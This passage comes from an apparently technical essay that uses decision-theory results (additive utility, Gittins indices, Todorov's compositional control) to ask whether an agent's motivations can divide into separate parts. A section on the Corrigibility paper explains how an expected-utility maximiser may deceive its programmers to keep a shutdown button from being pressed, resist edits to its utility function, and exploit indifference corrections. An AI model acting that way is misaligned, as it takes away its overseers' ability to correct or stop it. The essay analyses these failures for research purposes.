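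For the agent that values both at 11, the utility function needs a third term, an interaction of −4 that applies only when the agent has both goods, because 10 + 5 − 4 = 11. If we subtract this term from the cookie's value, ice cream is worth 10 and a cookie eaten with it is worth 1. If we subtract it from the ice cream's value, the cookie is worth 5 and the ice cream 6. Subtracting half from each gives 8 for the ice cream and 3 for the cookie, but then neither number is what the good is worth alone. The agent's preferences are equally consistent with all of these divisions, so the term does not belong to either good.

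Preferences over income can fail the test. Fishburn compared two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first pays either $5,000 in both of two years or $100,000 in both. The second pays $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other, with the order left to chance. He suspected that many people would prefer the second because it guarantees one year at $100,000. He thought additivity more reasonable when the aspects are different in kind, such as food and a visit to one's parents.

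### Parts that multiply

An interaction can also be positive. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first published in 1995) describes an agent that assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. If health and wealth are independent and each has probability 1/2, the expected utility is 2. If they always occur together, it rises to 2.5. The agent therefore cares about the correlation between health and wealth, so its utility function is not additive.

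Its preferences are still independent in a simpler sense. The agent prefers health whether or not it is wealthy, and wealth whether or not it is healthy. Bacchus and Grove call an aspect utility independent of the rest if the agent's preferences between gambles on that aspect stay the same whatever levels the other aspects are fixed at. This requirement is weaker than additivity because the other aspects can change how much utility is at stake, but not which gamble the agent prefers.

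Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explored the consequences of utility independence in their 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives, and Bacchus and Grove take the main result from it. If every set of aspects is utility independent of all the others, the utility function is either a sum of one term per aspect or a product of one factor per aspect, plus a constant. The health and wealth example has the product form. Health contributes a factor of 3 if present and 1 if absent, and wealth contributes 2 if present and 1 if absent. Multiplying the two factors and subtracting 1 gives 5 for both, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither, matching the original utilities.

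The agent that values the two desserts together at 11 also fits this form if we think of it as starting 12.5 units short of complete satisfaction. Ice cream reduces the shortfall to one fifth of its previous size, and a cookie reduces it to three fifths. Ice cream alone leaves a shortfall of 2.5, for a utility of 10, and a cookie alone leaves 7.5, for a utility of 5. Both together leave 12.5 × 1/5 × 3/5 = 1.5, for a utility of 11. Multiplying the two factors accounts for the interaction between the desserts, which in the sum belonged to neither one.

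This success with only two goods is not very informative, because a product can reproduce any interaction between two yes-or-no goods, provided that the agent wants each one whether or not it has the other. If the two desserts together were worth only 8, the agent would want a cookie when it had nothing else, but would prefer ice cream alone to ice cream with a cookie. Utility independence would fail because the agent's preference about the cookie would reverse. With three goods the product form is more restrictive, because a single constant has to account for three interactions between pairs and another among all three.

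Additive and multiplicative parts also differ in what an agent must know to use them. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so an agent with additive utility can evaluate the cookie term from the probability of a cookie alone. If the parts are multiplied, the agent generally needs the probability of each combination of cookie and ice cream outcomes. The ice cream part still has a definite form, but its contribution to a decision depends on what happens with the cookie.

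### Additive value without gambles

Gerard Debreu's 1960 theorem, which Fishburn restates and proves, gives conditions for additivity that involve no gambles. It applies to aspects that can vary continuously, such as quantities of food or the length of a phone call. The agent must rank all the options consistently, and small changes in an option must not cause abrupt changes in its rank. If at least three aspects matter, the only other condition needed is that when two options have the same level of one or more aspects, the choice between them does not depend on what those levels are. Someone who prefers two scoops and one cookie to one scoop and three cookies before a short phone call must have the same preference before a long one.

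Dividing utility between two aspects requires a stronger condition, roughly that trade-offs must add up. Suppose an agent is indifferent between one scoop with four cookies and two scoops with two cookies, so the second scoop is worth the same as the third and fourth cookies together. Suppose it is also indifferent between two scoops with five cookies and three scoops with four cookies, so the third scoop is worth the same as the fifth cookie. It must then be indifferent between one scoop with five cookies and three scoops with two cookies. Otherwise, no assignment of separate values to scoops and cookies can fit all its preferences.

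An agent's preferences can be additive in Debreu's sense and still fail Fishburn's test. An agent that values the two desserts together at 11 ranks the four outcomes in the same order as one that values them together at 15: both, ice cream, cookie, neither. The two agents therefore make the same choices when outcomes are certain, and the sum of 10 and 5 describes either of them. Only their choices between gambles reveal the interaction of −4. The health and wealth example is similar, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking of certain outcomes, but changes preferences between gambles.

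Whether a utility function divides into additive parts can therefore depend on which choices the agent faces. AIXI averages over many possible environments when it chooses, so it almost always compares gambles, and the relevant test is Fishburn's.

### Parts that overlap

Some utility functions are sums whose terms share aspects, which puts them between functions with a separate term for each aspect and functions that don't divide at all. Suppose the dessert agent also values coffee at 3, and a cookie with coffee is worth 2 more than the two separately. The interaction between ice cream and a cookie is still −4, and ice cream and coffee do not interact. All three together are worth 10 + 5 + 3 − 4 + 2 = 16.

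A utility function that adds one term per item can't produce these values, but the sum of two overlapping parts can. One part covers ice cream and the cookie, and the other covers the cookie and coffee. Bacchus and Grove call this generalised additive independence. Its test is the same as for ordinary additivity, except that the gambles must give the same probabilities for every combination within each part. For example, a gamble with an even chance of either all three items or just a cookie has an expected utility of (16 + 5)/2 = 10.5. An even chance of either ice cream with a cookie or coffee with a cookie has the same expected utility, (11 + 10)/2 = 10.5. The gambles differ only in whether ice cream and coffee come together, which doesn't matter to this agent.

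Bacchus and Grove wrote that they had not seen this idea defined explicitly before, although Fishburn's book already contained a theorem on gambles with overlapping parts. Engel and Wellman (2008) credit both Fishburn's 1967 work and Bacchus and Grove's paper.

We can also draw the structure as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between items that interact. In this example, lines connect ice cream to the cookie and the cookie to coffee. Bacchus and Grove leave two items unconnected if the agent does not care about the correlation between them once everything else is fixed. They proved that every utility function has a graph that captures all its independence relations of this kind. The function can be written as a sum with one part for each group of items that are all connected to one another and can't be extended to include another item. But the graph can miss further structure.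 If every pair among three items interacts, the graph gives a single part containing all three, even when the function is a sum of three simpler parts with two items each.

Overlap makes the content of each part less definite. In the coffee example, we could put the cookie's basic value of 5 in the ice cream part, in the coffee part or partly in each. The ice cream part could even assign 100 to a cookie and the coffee part −95. The total would be the same for every outcome, so the agent would make the same choices. We therefore can't infer from such a split that the agent has one motivation that craves cookies and another that hates them. Fishburn's exercises show that, in a chain of parts like this one, we can move any function of a shared aspect from one part to its neighbour in this way.

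Without overlap, the terms are much more definite. Fishburn proved that they can change only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. Ice cream therefore makes twice as much difference as a cookie in every additive version of Kokotajlo's example. Whether the agent gains 5 from having a cookie or loses 5 from lacking one depends only on the choice of zero point.

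### How many parts a function has

If a part can depend on anything, every utility function is a sum. Take any function *g* of the outcome and write

*u* = *g* + (*u* − *g*).

For example, *g* could assign 100 to rain and 0 to dry weather. The dessert agent's utility function would then have one part that rewards rain and another that penalizes it equally, although the agent is indifferent to the weather. Kokotajlo's observation is informative only if we restrict what each part can depend on. Otherwise it applies to every agent with a utility function, including any that Turner would consider to clearly have one motivation.

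Once we fix a list of aspects and forbid overlap, the number of parts is no longer arbitrary in the same way. Bacchus and Grove prove a lemma that if a utility function can be written as a sum in which no term combines certain aspects, and also as a sum in which no term combines certain others, then it can be written as a sum that avoids both combinations. It follows that there is a single finest division, whose parts we can merge but not split further.

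This helps clarify Turner's remark that an ice cream shard and a cookie shard may count as one sweet-food shard. If the two desserts together are worth 15, we can either keep separate terms for ice cream and cookies or combine them into one sweet-food term with values of 0, 5, 10 and 15. If together they are worth 11, an additive division without overlap has to use the combined term. The preferences set the maximum number of parts, but they do not determine whether an agent's motivations are divided that finely.

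The finest division also depends on how we describe outcomes. Suppose we describe the dessert outcomes by whether the agent has ice cream and whether it has exactly one of the two desserts. These two facts still identify each of the four outcomes. Kokotajlo's function was additive in ice cream and cookies, but it is not additive in the new aspects. It fails Fishburn's test because an even chance of ice cream alone or neither has expected utility 5, while an even chance of both or a cookie alone has expected utility 10. The new description is less natural, but the theorems take a list of aspects as given and provide no reason to prefer one list to another.

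Some natural lists give parts that nobody would call motivations. Standard AIXI maximises a discounted sum of rewards, with one term for each time step, so it would be indifferent between the gambles in Fishburn's example if the two yearly incomes were rewards. By this standard, its utility function has one part for each step, but the part for the tenth reward is not a separate motivation in the way that hunger is.

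The internal mechanisms need not match the mathematical parts either. An agent could look up the values 0, 5, 10 and 15 in a table. Its utility function would be additive, although no mechanism dealt with ice cream separately from cookies. Another agent could have one circuit that adds 10 for ice cream, another that adds 5 for a cookie and a third that subtracts 4 when the agent gets both. It would have separate mechanisms for the two goods even though its utility function was not additive. John Harsanyi's theorem covers the reverse process, in which several given preferences are combined into a weighted sum.

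Having one utility function neither implies nor excludes having separate parts. Kokotajlo's sum does not show that an agent has shards, because both terms are always in the function. The cookie is worth 5 whether or not the agent is in a bakery. Nothing in an additive utility function corresponds to a wish that appears only when someone notices a photograph. Kokotajlo also suggested that an agent's circuits might not all fire all the time, which shifts the disagreement from the form of the utility function to what it means for a part to activate.

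## What it means for a part to activate

Kokotajlo guessed that Turner meant that an agent runs a motivational circuit in some situations and not in others. Turner's definition fits other readings too, and the same agent can have separate motivations on one reading and lack them on another. If we take one part of an agent, such as a term in its utility function, its activation could mean any of four things:

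- Evaluation: the agent computes the part in this situation, although in other situations it does not.
- Relevance: the part assigns different values to the actions available now.
- Weight: the situation determines how much the part counts compared with the others.
- Outside control: someone other than the agent can switch the part on or off and leave the rest as it was.

The dessert agent assigns a utility of 10 to ice cream, 5 to a cookie and 15 to both. It is a useful test case because it has a single additive utility function that never changes.

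### Evaluating a part only sometimes

In the original shard theory, the parts that activate are computations. For example, the baby's early reflex of reaching for juice activates when a juice pouch is in view.

We can't tell from the dessert agent's utility function whether it works like this. A simple program would compute both terms for every action it considered, and the cookie term would be 0 whenever there were no cookies. Another program could check for cookies first, skip the term if there were none, and make the same choices with less computation. On the evaluation reading, the cookie part is always on in the first program but switches on only when there are cookies in the second. So Turner can't infer from the single utility function that an agent has no such parts, and Kokotajlo can't infer that it has them from the fact that the function is a sum.

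Another problem is that this reading, applied literally to neural networks, would make every circuit always active, because an ordinary network carries out all its multiplications on every input. People who say that a circuit "fires" usually mean that its output is well above zero, but the zero point of a term in a utility function is arbitrary. If we count the lack of a cookie as a loss of 5, the cookie term outputs −5 exactly where there are no cookies. Moving the zero point does not change the difference that the term makes between one action and another.

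### Making a difference between actions

A term has no effect on a decision when its expected value is the same for every available action. Suppose the dessert agent comes to an ice cream stall that sells no cookies, and can either queue or leave. Queuing gets it ice cream with probability 0.9, so the expected value of the ice cream term is 9 for queuing and 0 for leaving. The cookie term is 0 for both. The agent may compute the cookie term, but deleting it would not change the choice. The same is true if the agent has a cookie in its bag that it will eat either way, since the term then adds 5 to the value of both actions.

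On the relevance reading, the agent's two terms can activate independently, because either dessert can be available with or without the other. Both terms are relevant in a café that sells both desserts, only the ice cream term at the stall, only the cookie term in a bakery without a freezer, and neither in an empty car park. These are the four combinations that Turner's condition requires.

Someone who shares Turner's view could reply that only the agent's surroundings have changed. A person who would love a cookie still wants one when the stall has none, and we would not normally say that their wish had switched off. Whether a part is relevant depends on how it relates to the available options, whereas the photograph on the shelf seems to change something in the person.

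Under a stricter test, a part is active only if removing it would change what the agent does. Suppose the café allows one dessert per customer, and the ice cream may run out before the agent is served. If ice cream is 90 per cent likely, its expected value is 9, against 5 for the cookie, and removing the cookie term doesn't change the agent's choice. If ice cream is 40 per cent likely, its expected value is 4, so the agent chooses the cookie, and removing the cookie term would change that choice. Whether the cookie term is active now depends on how likely ice cream is, so the parts are less independent under the stricter test.

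A more serious difficulty is that an agent that looks far enough ahead can nearly always influence its later access to cookies. Suppose the stall has two exits, one an hour's walk from a bakery and the other 70 minutes' walk, and the agent values a cookie 1 per cent less for each minute of delay. A cookie is worth about 2.74 to it by the shorter route and 2.47 by the longer one. The cookie term is therefore higher for the first exit, even though no cookie is nearby. For an agent that considers only the next ten minutes, the term is 0 for both exits.

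Walking routes are only one example. Money spent on ice cream can't be spent on cookies, and an agent that avoids accidents can eat more cookies later. A term in a far-sighted maximiser's expected utility should therefore seldom have the same value for every action. This is an inference from the definition of expected utility, not a published theorem. It has exceptions, such as when the last cookies are gone for good or when nothing comes afterwards, as in the maze experiments, where reaching the cheese ended the episode.

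Measuring relevance by degree helps a little. One measure is the gap between the highest and lowest values that the cookie term gives to the available actions, which is about a quarter of a unit at the two exits and 5 in the bakery. The term is then faintly active almost everywhere and strongly active in a few places, but any threshold for calling it "on" is arbitrary. Similarly, a shard that began as a reflex could end up with some influence in most situations. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, explains that a shard's computations can chain together and come to respond to a wider range of inputs.

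### Weights that depend on the body

Under the weight reading, the dessert agent's parts don't activate, because nothing the agent observes can change how much ice cream counts relative to a cookie. But a single fixed utility function can make food count for more at some times than at others if the outcomes it is defined over include the agent's own condition.

Two neuroscientists, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out a function of this kind for animals. Homeostasis is the regulation of bodily variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, around a preferred level called the set point. In their model the animal has a "drive", a single number that grows as its body moves away from the set point. If *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>N</sub> are the sizes of the deviations in each variable, the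 drive is

*D* = (*d*<sub>1</sub><sup>*n*</sup> + … + *d*<sub>N</sub><sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>,

where *m* and *n* are constants that set the shape of the function. The reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

To see how this changes the value of food, suppose that *n* = 4, *m* = 2, and one unit of food reduces the animal's food deficit by 1.

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
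|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

The same unit of food is worth five times as much to the hungrier animal. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that if the animal discounts later rewards, the policy that earns the most total reward also keeps the discounted total of its drive as low as possible. An agent can therefore maximise one fixed function while the weights it gives to different rewards vary.

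The last row of the table counts against independence, because thirst reduces the reward for food from 5 to 2.9. Keramati and Gutkin chose constants that produce this effect, with *n* greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1, because experiments show that needs compete. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus. The competition comes from taking the root. If *m* were 1, the drive would be a sum of separate terms, one for each need, and a unit of food would earn a hungry animal the same reward however thirsty it was. Food would still matter more to a hungry animal, so the weight of each need would vary, but the other needs would not affect it. An agent with one function can therefore have independent or competing weights, depending on the function's shape.

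The model also explains some cases in which a cue prompts a response before the need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each day after a distinctive signal. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, an agent that could start a warming response at the signal learned to do so because the response reduced the subsequent deviation from normal temperature.

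A photograph could affect a maximiser in the same way if it predicted something, such as a visit. But a photograph that has been on the shelf for years predicts very little. If it makes a person care more about seeing their parents without giving them any new information, we need a model in which the context itself changes what motivates them.

### Contexts that select motivations

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) models an agent with a "motivational salience function" and a fixed preference relation. The salience function specifies which properties of the options matter to the agent in each context, and the preference relation ranks bundles of those properties. In any context, the agent ignores the properties that are not salient and picks the option whose remaining properties it ranks highest.

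In one of their examples, a dinner guest called William is choosing a piece of fruit. He prefers large fruit, but he thinks it impolite to take the last fruit of its kind, and politeness matters more to him than size. When offered two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes him lose his inhibitions and he takes the banana. Politeness is no longer salient, so he sees only one big fruit and three small ones.

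No fixed ranking of the fruits explains both choices, because the apples and the banana were on offer each time. But William's ranking of property bundles never changes. A polite choice of a small fruit still ranks above an impolite choice of a big one whenever politeness is salient. This is close to shard theory, in which something in the surroundings switches a motivation on or off. The model limits how freely a change of motivation can be invented to explain an odd choice, because two contexts can differ in which properties are salient only if they also differ in some identifiable way, such as the presence of chocolate.

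William doesn't quite meet Turner's condition. His concern for politeness switches on and off, but size matters to him in every context, so he shows only two of the four combinations. We could add the other two by supposing that size stops mattering to him after a large meal. Dietrich and List's framework allows motivations to vary independently but doesn't require it.

The same choices also fit a description in which nothing switches. Dietrich and List point out that the set of salient properties can always be held constant by including every property, even the presence of chocolate, and using the preference relation to explain the differences in choice. William then has a single standing preference that ranks politeness above size when there is no chocolate and ignores politeness when there is. They say such explanations may be psychologically unrealistic, since the agent would have to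 attend to a very large number of properties at once. They suggest choosing between explanations by using evidence other than choices, including what people say about their reasons and how their brains respond to particular properties.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related doubt about what it means for a context to select a property. In his example, someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which cup colour is the only selected property would fit the choice equally well, although colour is not the person's reason. Varying the cups would expose this mistake. A similar test would not settle William's case, because the model with switching and the model with one large preference give the same results for every combination of fruit.

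### An agent that can move its own switch

If the situation sets the weights, an agent that can influence the situation can influence its own motivations. Consider an agent that values food when a flag is at 1 and rest when the flag is at 0. It can obtain either 10 units of food or 4 units of rest, and it can move the flag beforehand at no cost. We can write its preferences as one utility function,

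*u* = *f* × food + (1 − *f*) × rest,

where *f* is the position of the flag when the agent eats or rests. What the agent does about the flag depends on how it judges the future.

An agent that maximises the combined function can get 10 with the flag at 1 but only 4 with it at 0, so it moves the flag to 1 and eats. It would give up to 6 units to get the flag there or to stop anyone from moving it back. The rest term is part of its utility function, but the agent acts so that this term never applies.

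Another agent might judge everything by its current motivation. With the flag at 0, it values only rest, including future rest. It foresees that moving the flag to 1 would make it seek food and get no rest, which it now regards as a loss of 4. It therefore keeps the flag at 0, even though 10 units of food are within reach. If it had started with the flag at 1, it would have kept it there instead. The shopper who stays out of the sweets aisle behaves like this agent, since their current motivations favour keeping another one inactive.

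A short-sighted agent, which considers only what it can get at this step, has no reason to move the flag, because doing so brings neither food nor rest immediately. It rests when the flag is at 0 and eats when something else moves the flag to 1. This agent comes closest to the everyday idea of wants that come and go, because it does not plan.

None of the three is independent in Turner's sense, because a single flag can't turn both motivations on or both off. Independence would require two flags, one for food and one for rest. A far-sighted maximiser of the combined function would then prefer both flags at 1 if it could get both goods, since each extra active motivation would be another source of utility.

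The homeostatic animal does not manipulate its own weights in this way, even though it values food more when it is hungry. Suppose its only deviation is a food deficit of 1, which gives a drive of 1. Eating one unit immediately earns a reward of 1. If it first starved until the deficit was 3, the drive would rise to 9, a punishment of 8, and eating three units would then earn 9. The total is again 1, and the animal does worse if it discounts future rewards, because the punishment comes first. In the flag agent's function, by contrast, moving the flag from 0 to 1 carries no penalty and raises the best attainable utility from 4 to 10. Whether an agent with variable weights interferes with them therefore depends on whether its utility function makes some settings of the weights better than others.

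### Two utility functions and a button

The flag agent raises a small version of a problem that AI researchers study in work on shutting machines down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent with one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down. A button determines which function applies. The agent acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again.

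Soares and colleagues prove that the agent tends to steer towards whichever case is worth more to it. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will accept a loss to keep the programmers from pressing the button, for instance by deceiving them. If it is worth too much, the agent will accept a loss to get the button pressed. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal explanation of the paper, stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on any special feature of shutdown. They also apply to an agent that switches between food and rest.

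We can make the two cases equally valuable by adding a fixed bonus to one of them, but they stay equal only until the agent's prospects change. In the flag example, we could add 6 to the utility of every outcome in which the flag is at 0. The agent could then get 10 either way and would have no reason to touch the flag, but the two cases would become unequal if, for example, it found more food. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction that adjusts to each action the agent might take.

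This correction has two faults. The agent no longer cares whether the button works, and will not accept even the smallest loss to ensure that machines it builds also obey it. The agent can also gain by having the button pressed after bad news. In one example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so it builds an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so after a press the correction credits the agent with the 10 it would expect without one. Arbital's *Utility indifference* uses "switch problem" for the general task of making an agent want to keep the button and its effect on behaviour without trying to prevent or cause a press, and describes the problem as open.

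These results limit how a far-sighted maximiser can have switched motivations. If the weather sets the flag, the agent can prepare for both positions, but it has to act on whichever motivation is on. If the agent can reach the flag, the situation controls which motivation is on only while the agent has no preference about it.

### Switches in someone else's hands

An outsider can try to switch off one of the dessert agent's terms by editing the agent. Suppose a programmer built it with one number for ice cream and another for cookies. Changing the cookie number from 5 to 0 makes the agent ignore cookies without changing its interest in ice cream. The programmer can also set the ice cream number to 0, so all four combinations of on and off are possible. If the agent instead stores a list of four utilities, the programmer has to change two of them, the value of a cookie alone from 5 to 0 and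 that of both desserts from 15 to 10. This edit has the same effect on the agent's choices, but the list had no separate cookie part to switch off. On this reading, as on the evaluation reading, the answer depends on how the agent is built. Turner's evidence from the maze network is of this type, because researchers added and subtracted directions in the network's activity.

A far-sighted agent would have a reason to prevent the edit. Its present utility function assigns 15 to a future with both desserts and 10 to one in which it no longer bothers with cookies, so it would give up as much as 5 to keep the programmer away. Soares and colleagues point out that expected utility maximisers in general usually do better by their current utility function if they keep maximising it. The flag agent that maximises the combined function would also resist a change to that function, though it is willing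 to move the flag, because the flag is an input to the function.

Outsiders can also influence an agent through its inputs. Keramati and Gutkin discuss experiments in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach through a tube. When water arrived by both routes, the animals stopped responding after the same total amount, regardless of how much came by each route. An experimenter can therefore stop an animal from seeking water by putting water in its stomach, even though the animal would not work for water delivered that way. In the model, the water removes the deficit but leaves the drive function unchanged. We would describe this as satisfying the animal's thirst, not removing its capacity for thirst. Being able to stop a behaviour from outside does not show which of these the experimenter has done.

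The table applies the four readings to the agents in this section. The entries for the two dessert agents assume the additive function, and the entries for the homeostatic animal assume the constants that make needs compete.

| Agent | Does it evaluate a part only in some situations? | Are there situations where a part makes no difference? | Does a part's weight vary with the situation? | Can an outsider switch one part alone? |
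|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted dessert agent | Depends on the program | Yes, wherever that dessert is out of reach | No | Yes, if it has a separate number for each dessert |
| Far-sighted dessert agent | Depends on the program | Seldom | No | Yes, on the same condition, but the agent has a reason to resist |
| Homeostatic animal | The model leaves this open | Yes, but seldom if it looks far ahead | Yes, and each need affects the weight of the others | Not cleanly: feeding it also makes water more rewarding if it is thirsty |
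| William, the dinner guest | The model leaves this open | Yes, for example when every fruit is equally polite to take | Yes for politeness, no for size | Yes for politeness, by bringing in chocolate |
| Flag agent with the combined function | Depends on the program | Yes, for rest while the flag is fixed at 1 | Yes, but food and rest never count together | No, moving the flag switches both |

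## Optimal policies built from separately computed parts

An optimal agent with a separate subroutine for each dessert is easy to program. It is harder to have each part calculate without information about the others and still get an optimal agent when a simple rule combines the results. Mathematicians have found the exact conditions under which this works in some kinds of decision problem. The rule may pick the highest score, take a weighted average or add the parts' values, and the parts are independent in a different way under each rule.

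### Scoring each option alone

In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options and learns about each one by trying it. Working out the best policy directly means considering every combination of the options' states. With ten options and ten states for each, there are 10<sup>10</sup> combinations. John Gittins found that the agent can instead score each option without considering the others, and always choose the option with the highest score. This score is now called the Gittins index.

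*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) introduces the idea with a problem called Pandora's box. An agent faces several boxes and knows how likely each prize is in each box. It can open as many as it likes, paying a cost each time, but can keep only one prize. In the paper's example, one box is already open and contains 10, and opening either of the other two costs 1. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty.

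If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1. It would get 14 half the time and otherwise keep the 10, so its expected payoff after the cost is 11. Box 2 would give it 10.6. But the agent can open both, so it does better to start with box 2 and open box 1 only if box 2 is empty. This policy is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

The Gittins index gives the right order. The index of a closed box is the guaranteed prize *g* that would make the agent indifferent between opening the box and stopping with *g*. At that value, the expected improvement on *g* equals the cost of opening the box. For box 1, ½(14 − *g*) = 1, so *g* = 12. For box 2, (18 − *g*)/5 = 1, so *g* = 13. The index of an open box is the prize inside it, here 10. An agent that always chooses the highest index opens box 2, then box 1 if box 2 is empty, and then takes the best prize. The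 calculation for box 2 did not use the contents of either of the other boxes.

The general definition replaces the boxes with any processes that produce rewards and change state when the agent chooses them. It defines each process's index by supposing that the agent has only that process and a fixed alternative, which it can take at any time to stop. The index is the value of the alternative at which stopping now and continuing for at least one more step are equally good. Scully and Terenin prove that a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses an option with the highest index.

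### Why the highest index wins

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives an intuitive proof of this result using an imaginary charge for each play. The Princeton University blog post *bandit theory part i* (2016) explains that when the agent discounts later rewards, an option's index is the largest charge per play the agent would be willing to pay for it. Suppose each option's charge starts equal to its index. If the index later falls below the charge, the charge drops to match it, but the charge never rises.

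For example, suppose each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Option A gives 2 on the first play, 8 on the second and nothing after that. Option B always gives 3. Playing A twice gives a discounted reward of 2 + 4 = 6. If each play carries a charge of *c*, the discounted charges total 1.5*c*, so the agent breaks even at *c* = 4, which is A's index at the start. B's index is 3. After one play, A's index rises to 8, but its charge stays at 4. After two plays, both fall to zero.

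The agent following the highest-index policy plays A twice and then B forever. Its rewards are worth 2 + 4 + 1.5 = 7.5, and its charges of 4, 4, 3, 3 and so on are also worth 7.5.

Under any policy, expected rewards cannot exceed expected charges, because the charges are high enough to leave no expected profit on any option. Under the highest-index policy the two are equal, because the agent never abandons an option whose index is above its charge. This policy also produces the largest possible discounted total of charges. Each option's charges can only fall over time, and they come in the same order whenever the agent plays it, so always choosing the highest index puts the largest charges first. Therefore, no other policy can have higher expected rewards.

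Playing B once before A brings the agent only 6.75, because a charge of 3 comes before the charges of 4. Playing A once and then B forever brings only 5, although the charges are worth 7, because the agent gives up the reward of 8 that made A worth starting.

Although each option has its own score, the optimal value of a set of options is not simply the sum of what each would add alone. Weber also proved that this value is submodular, which means that a new option adds no more value to a large set than to a smaller set within it. In the box example, if the agent starts with the certain prize of 10, access to box 1 alone adds 1 and access to box 2 alone adds 0.6, but access to both adds only 1.4.

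### Options that change while they wait

The theorem requires that the options be independent, that the agent advance one at a time, and that an option not change until the agent chooses it again. Theorists call problems that break the last condition restless bandits.

To illustrate the failure, suppose the dessert agent can eat one dessert per step, and a reward loses 10 per cent of its value with each step of delay. Ice cream has an index of 10 and a cookie an index of 5. If both desserts remain available, eating the ice cream first is worth 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 and eating the cookie first is worth 5 + 9 = 14, so following the indices gives the higher total. Now suppose another customer will buy the cookie unless the agent takes it immediately. The indices are unchanged, but following them is now worth only 10, while eating the cookie first is still worth 14. The cookie's index is calculated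 separately, so it doesn't account for what happens to the cookie while the agent is doing something else.

Many ordinary wants are restless in this sense. A person gets hungrier during a long call to their parents, and Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic animal would get hungrier while it looked for water. The theorem therefore does not cover these wants, even if each had its own well-defined score.

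Each option must also have only one way to advance. Suppose the agent could take box 1 without opening it first. With no other prizes, taking it unopened would be worth 7, and paying to look first would be worth 6, because the agent would keep the contents either way. With 10 available in another box, taking box 1 unopened is still worth 7, but looking first is worth 11. The best way to use box 1 depends on what else is available, so the agent can't decide by considering box 1 alone. Similarly, a person who wants to see their parents can make a short phone call or visit for a weekend, and the better choice depends on what else they want to do.

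Scully and Terenin describe the optimality theorem as rather fragile and report that the researcher Tor Lattimore called its setting the "miraculous case". They also discuss problems where the index is not optimal but still performs very well.

In this setting, the options are highly independent by two of the senses of activation from the previous section. The agent needs to re-evaluate only the option it has just advanced, because the others haven't changed. An outsider can add or remove either closed box without changing the other's index, so all four combinations of present and absent boxes are possible. However, both boxes contain the same kind of prize, so an agent that wants only money would have two separate indices but one motivation. The indices would resemble the bids of shards only if each option served a different want. Even then, the agent would follow the highest index and ignore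 the others.

### A mixture of controllers

Emanuel Todorov found a class of problems in which several parts influence each action at once. His *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) describes the parts as controllers "pursuing their own agendas" and proves that a suitable mixture of them is optimal.

In his basic problem, the agent is in some state *x*. If it does nothing, it moves at random to a new state *x*′ with probability *p*(*x*′|*x*). It can change these probabilities to *u*(*x*′|*x*), but it pays a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *u* and *p*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It also pays a cost *q*(*x*) for each step it spends in state *x*, and a final cost *f*(*x*) when it reaches a state that ends the task. Let *v*(*x*) be the lowest expected total cost from *x*. Then

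*v*(*x*) = min<sub>*u*</sub> [*q*(*x*) + Σ *u*(*x*′|*x*) log(*u*(*x*′|*x*)/*p*(*x*′|*x*)) + Σ *u*(*x*′|*x*) *v*(*x*′)],

where the sums run over all possible next states. Todorov defines the desirability of a state as *z*(*x*) = exp(−*v*(*x*)), so states with low expected costs have high desirability. The two sums then combine into a single sum of *u* log(*u*/(*pz*)), which is smallest when *u* is proportional to *pz*. The optimal controller is therefore

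*u*\*(*x*′|*x*) = *p*(*x*′|*x*) *z*(*x*′) / *G*(*x*), with *G*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*′|*x*) *z*(*x*′).

Substituting this into the first equation gives *v*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) − log *G*(*x*), or equivalently

*z*(*x*) = exp(−*q*(*x*)) Σ *p*(*x*′|*x*) *z*(*x*′).

This equation is linear in *z*, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Suppose we have solved several component problems that differ only in their final costs, and that component *k* has desirability *z<sub>k</sub>* and optimal controller *u<sub>k</sub>*\*. If a new problem's desirability is Σ *w<sub>k</sub>z<sub>k</sub>* at every final state, it must be the same weighted sum at every other state.

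To find the new controller, we put this sum into the formula for *u*\*. Each term *p*(*x*′|*x*)*z<sub>k</sub>*(*x*′) equals *u<sub>k</sub>*\*(*x*′|*x*)*G<sub>k</sub>*(*x*), and the linear equation says that *G<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) = exp(*q*(*x*))*z<sub>k</sub>*(*x*). The factor exp(*q*(*x*)) is the same for every component, so it cancels, leaving

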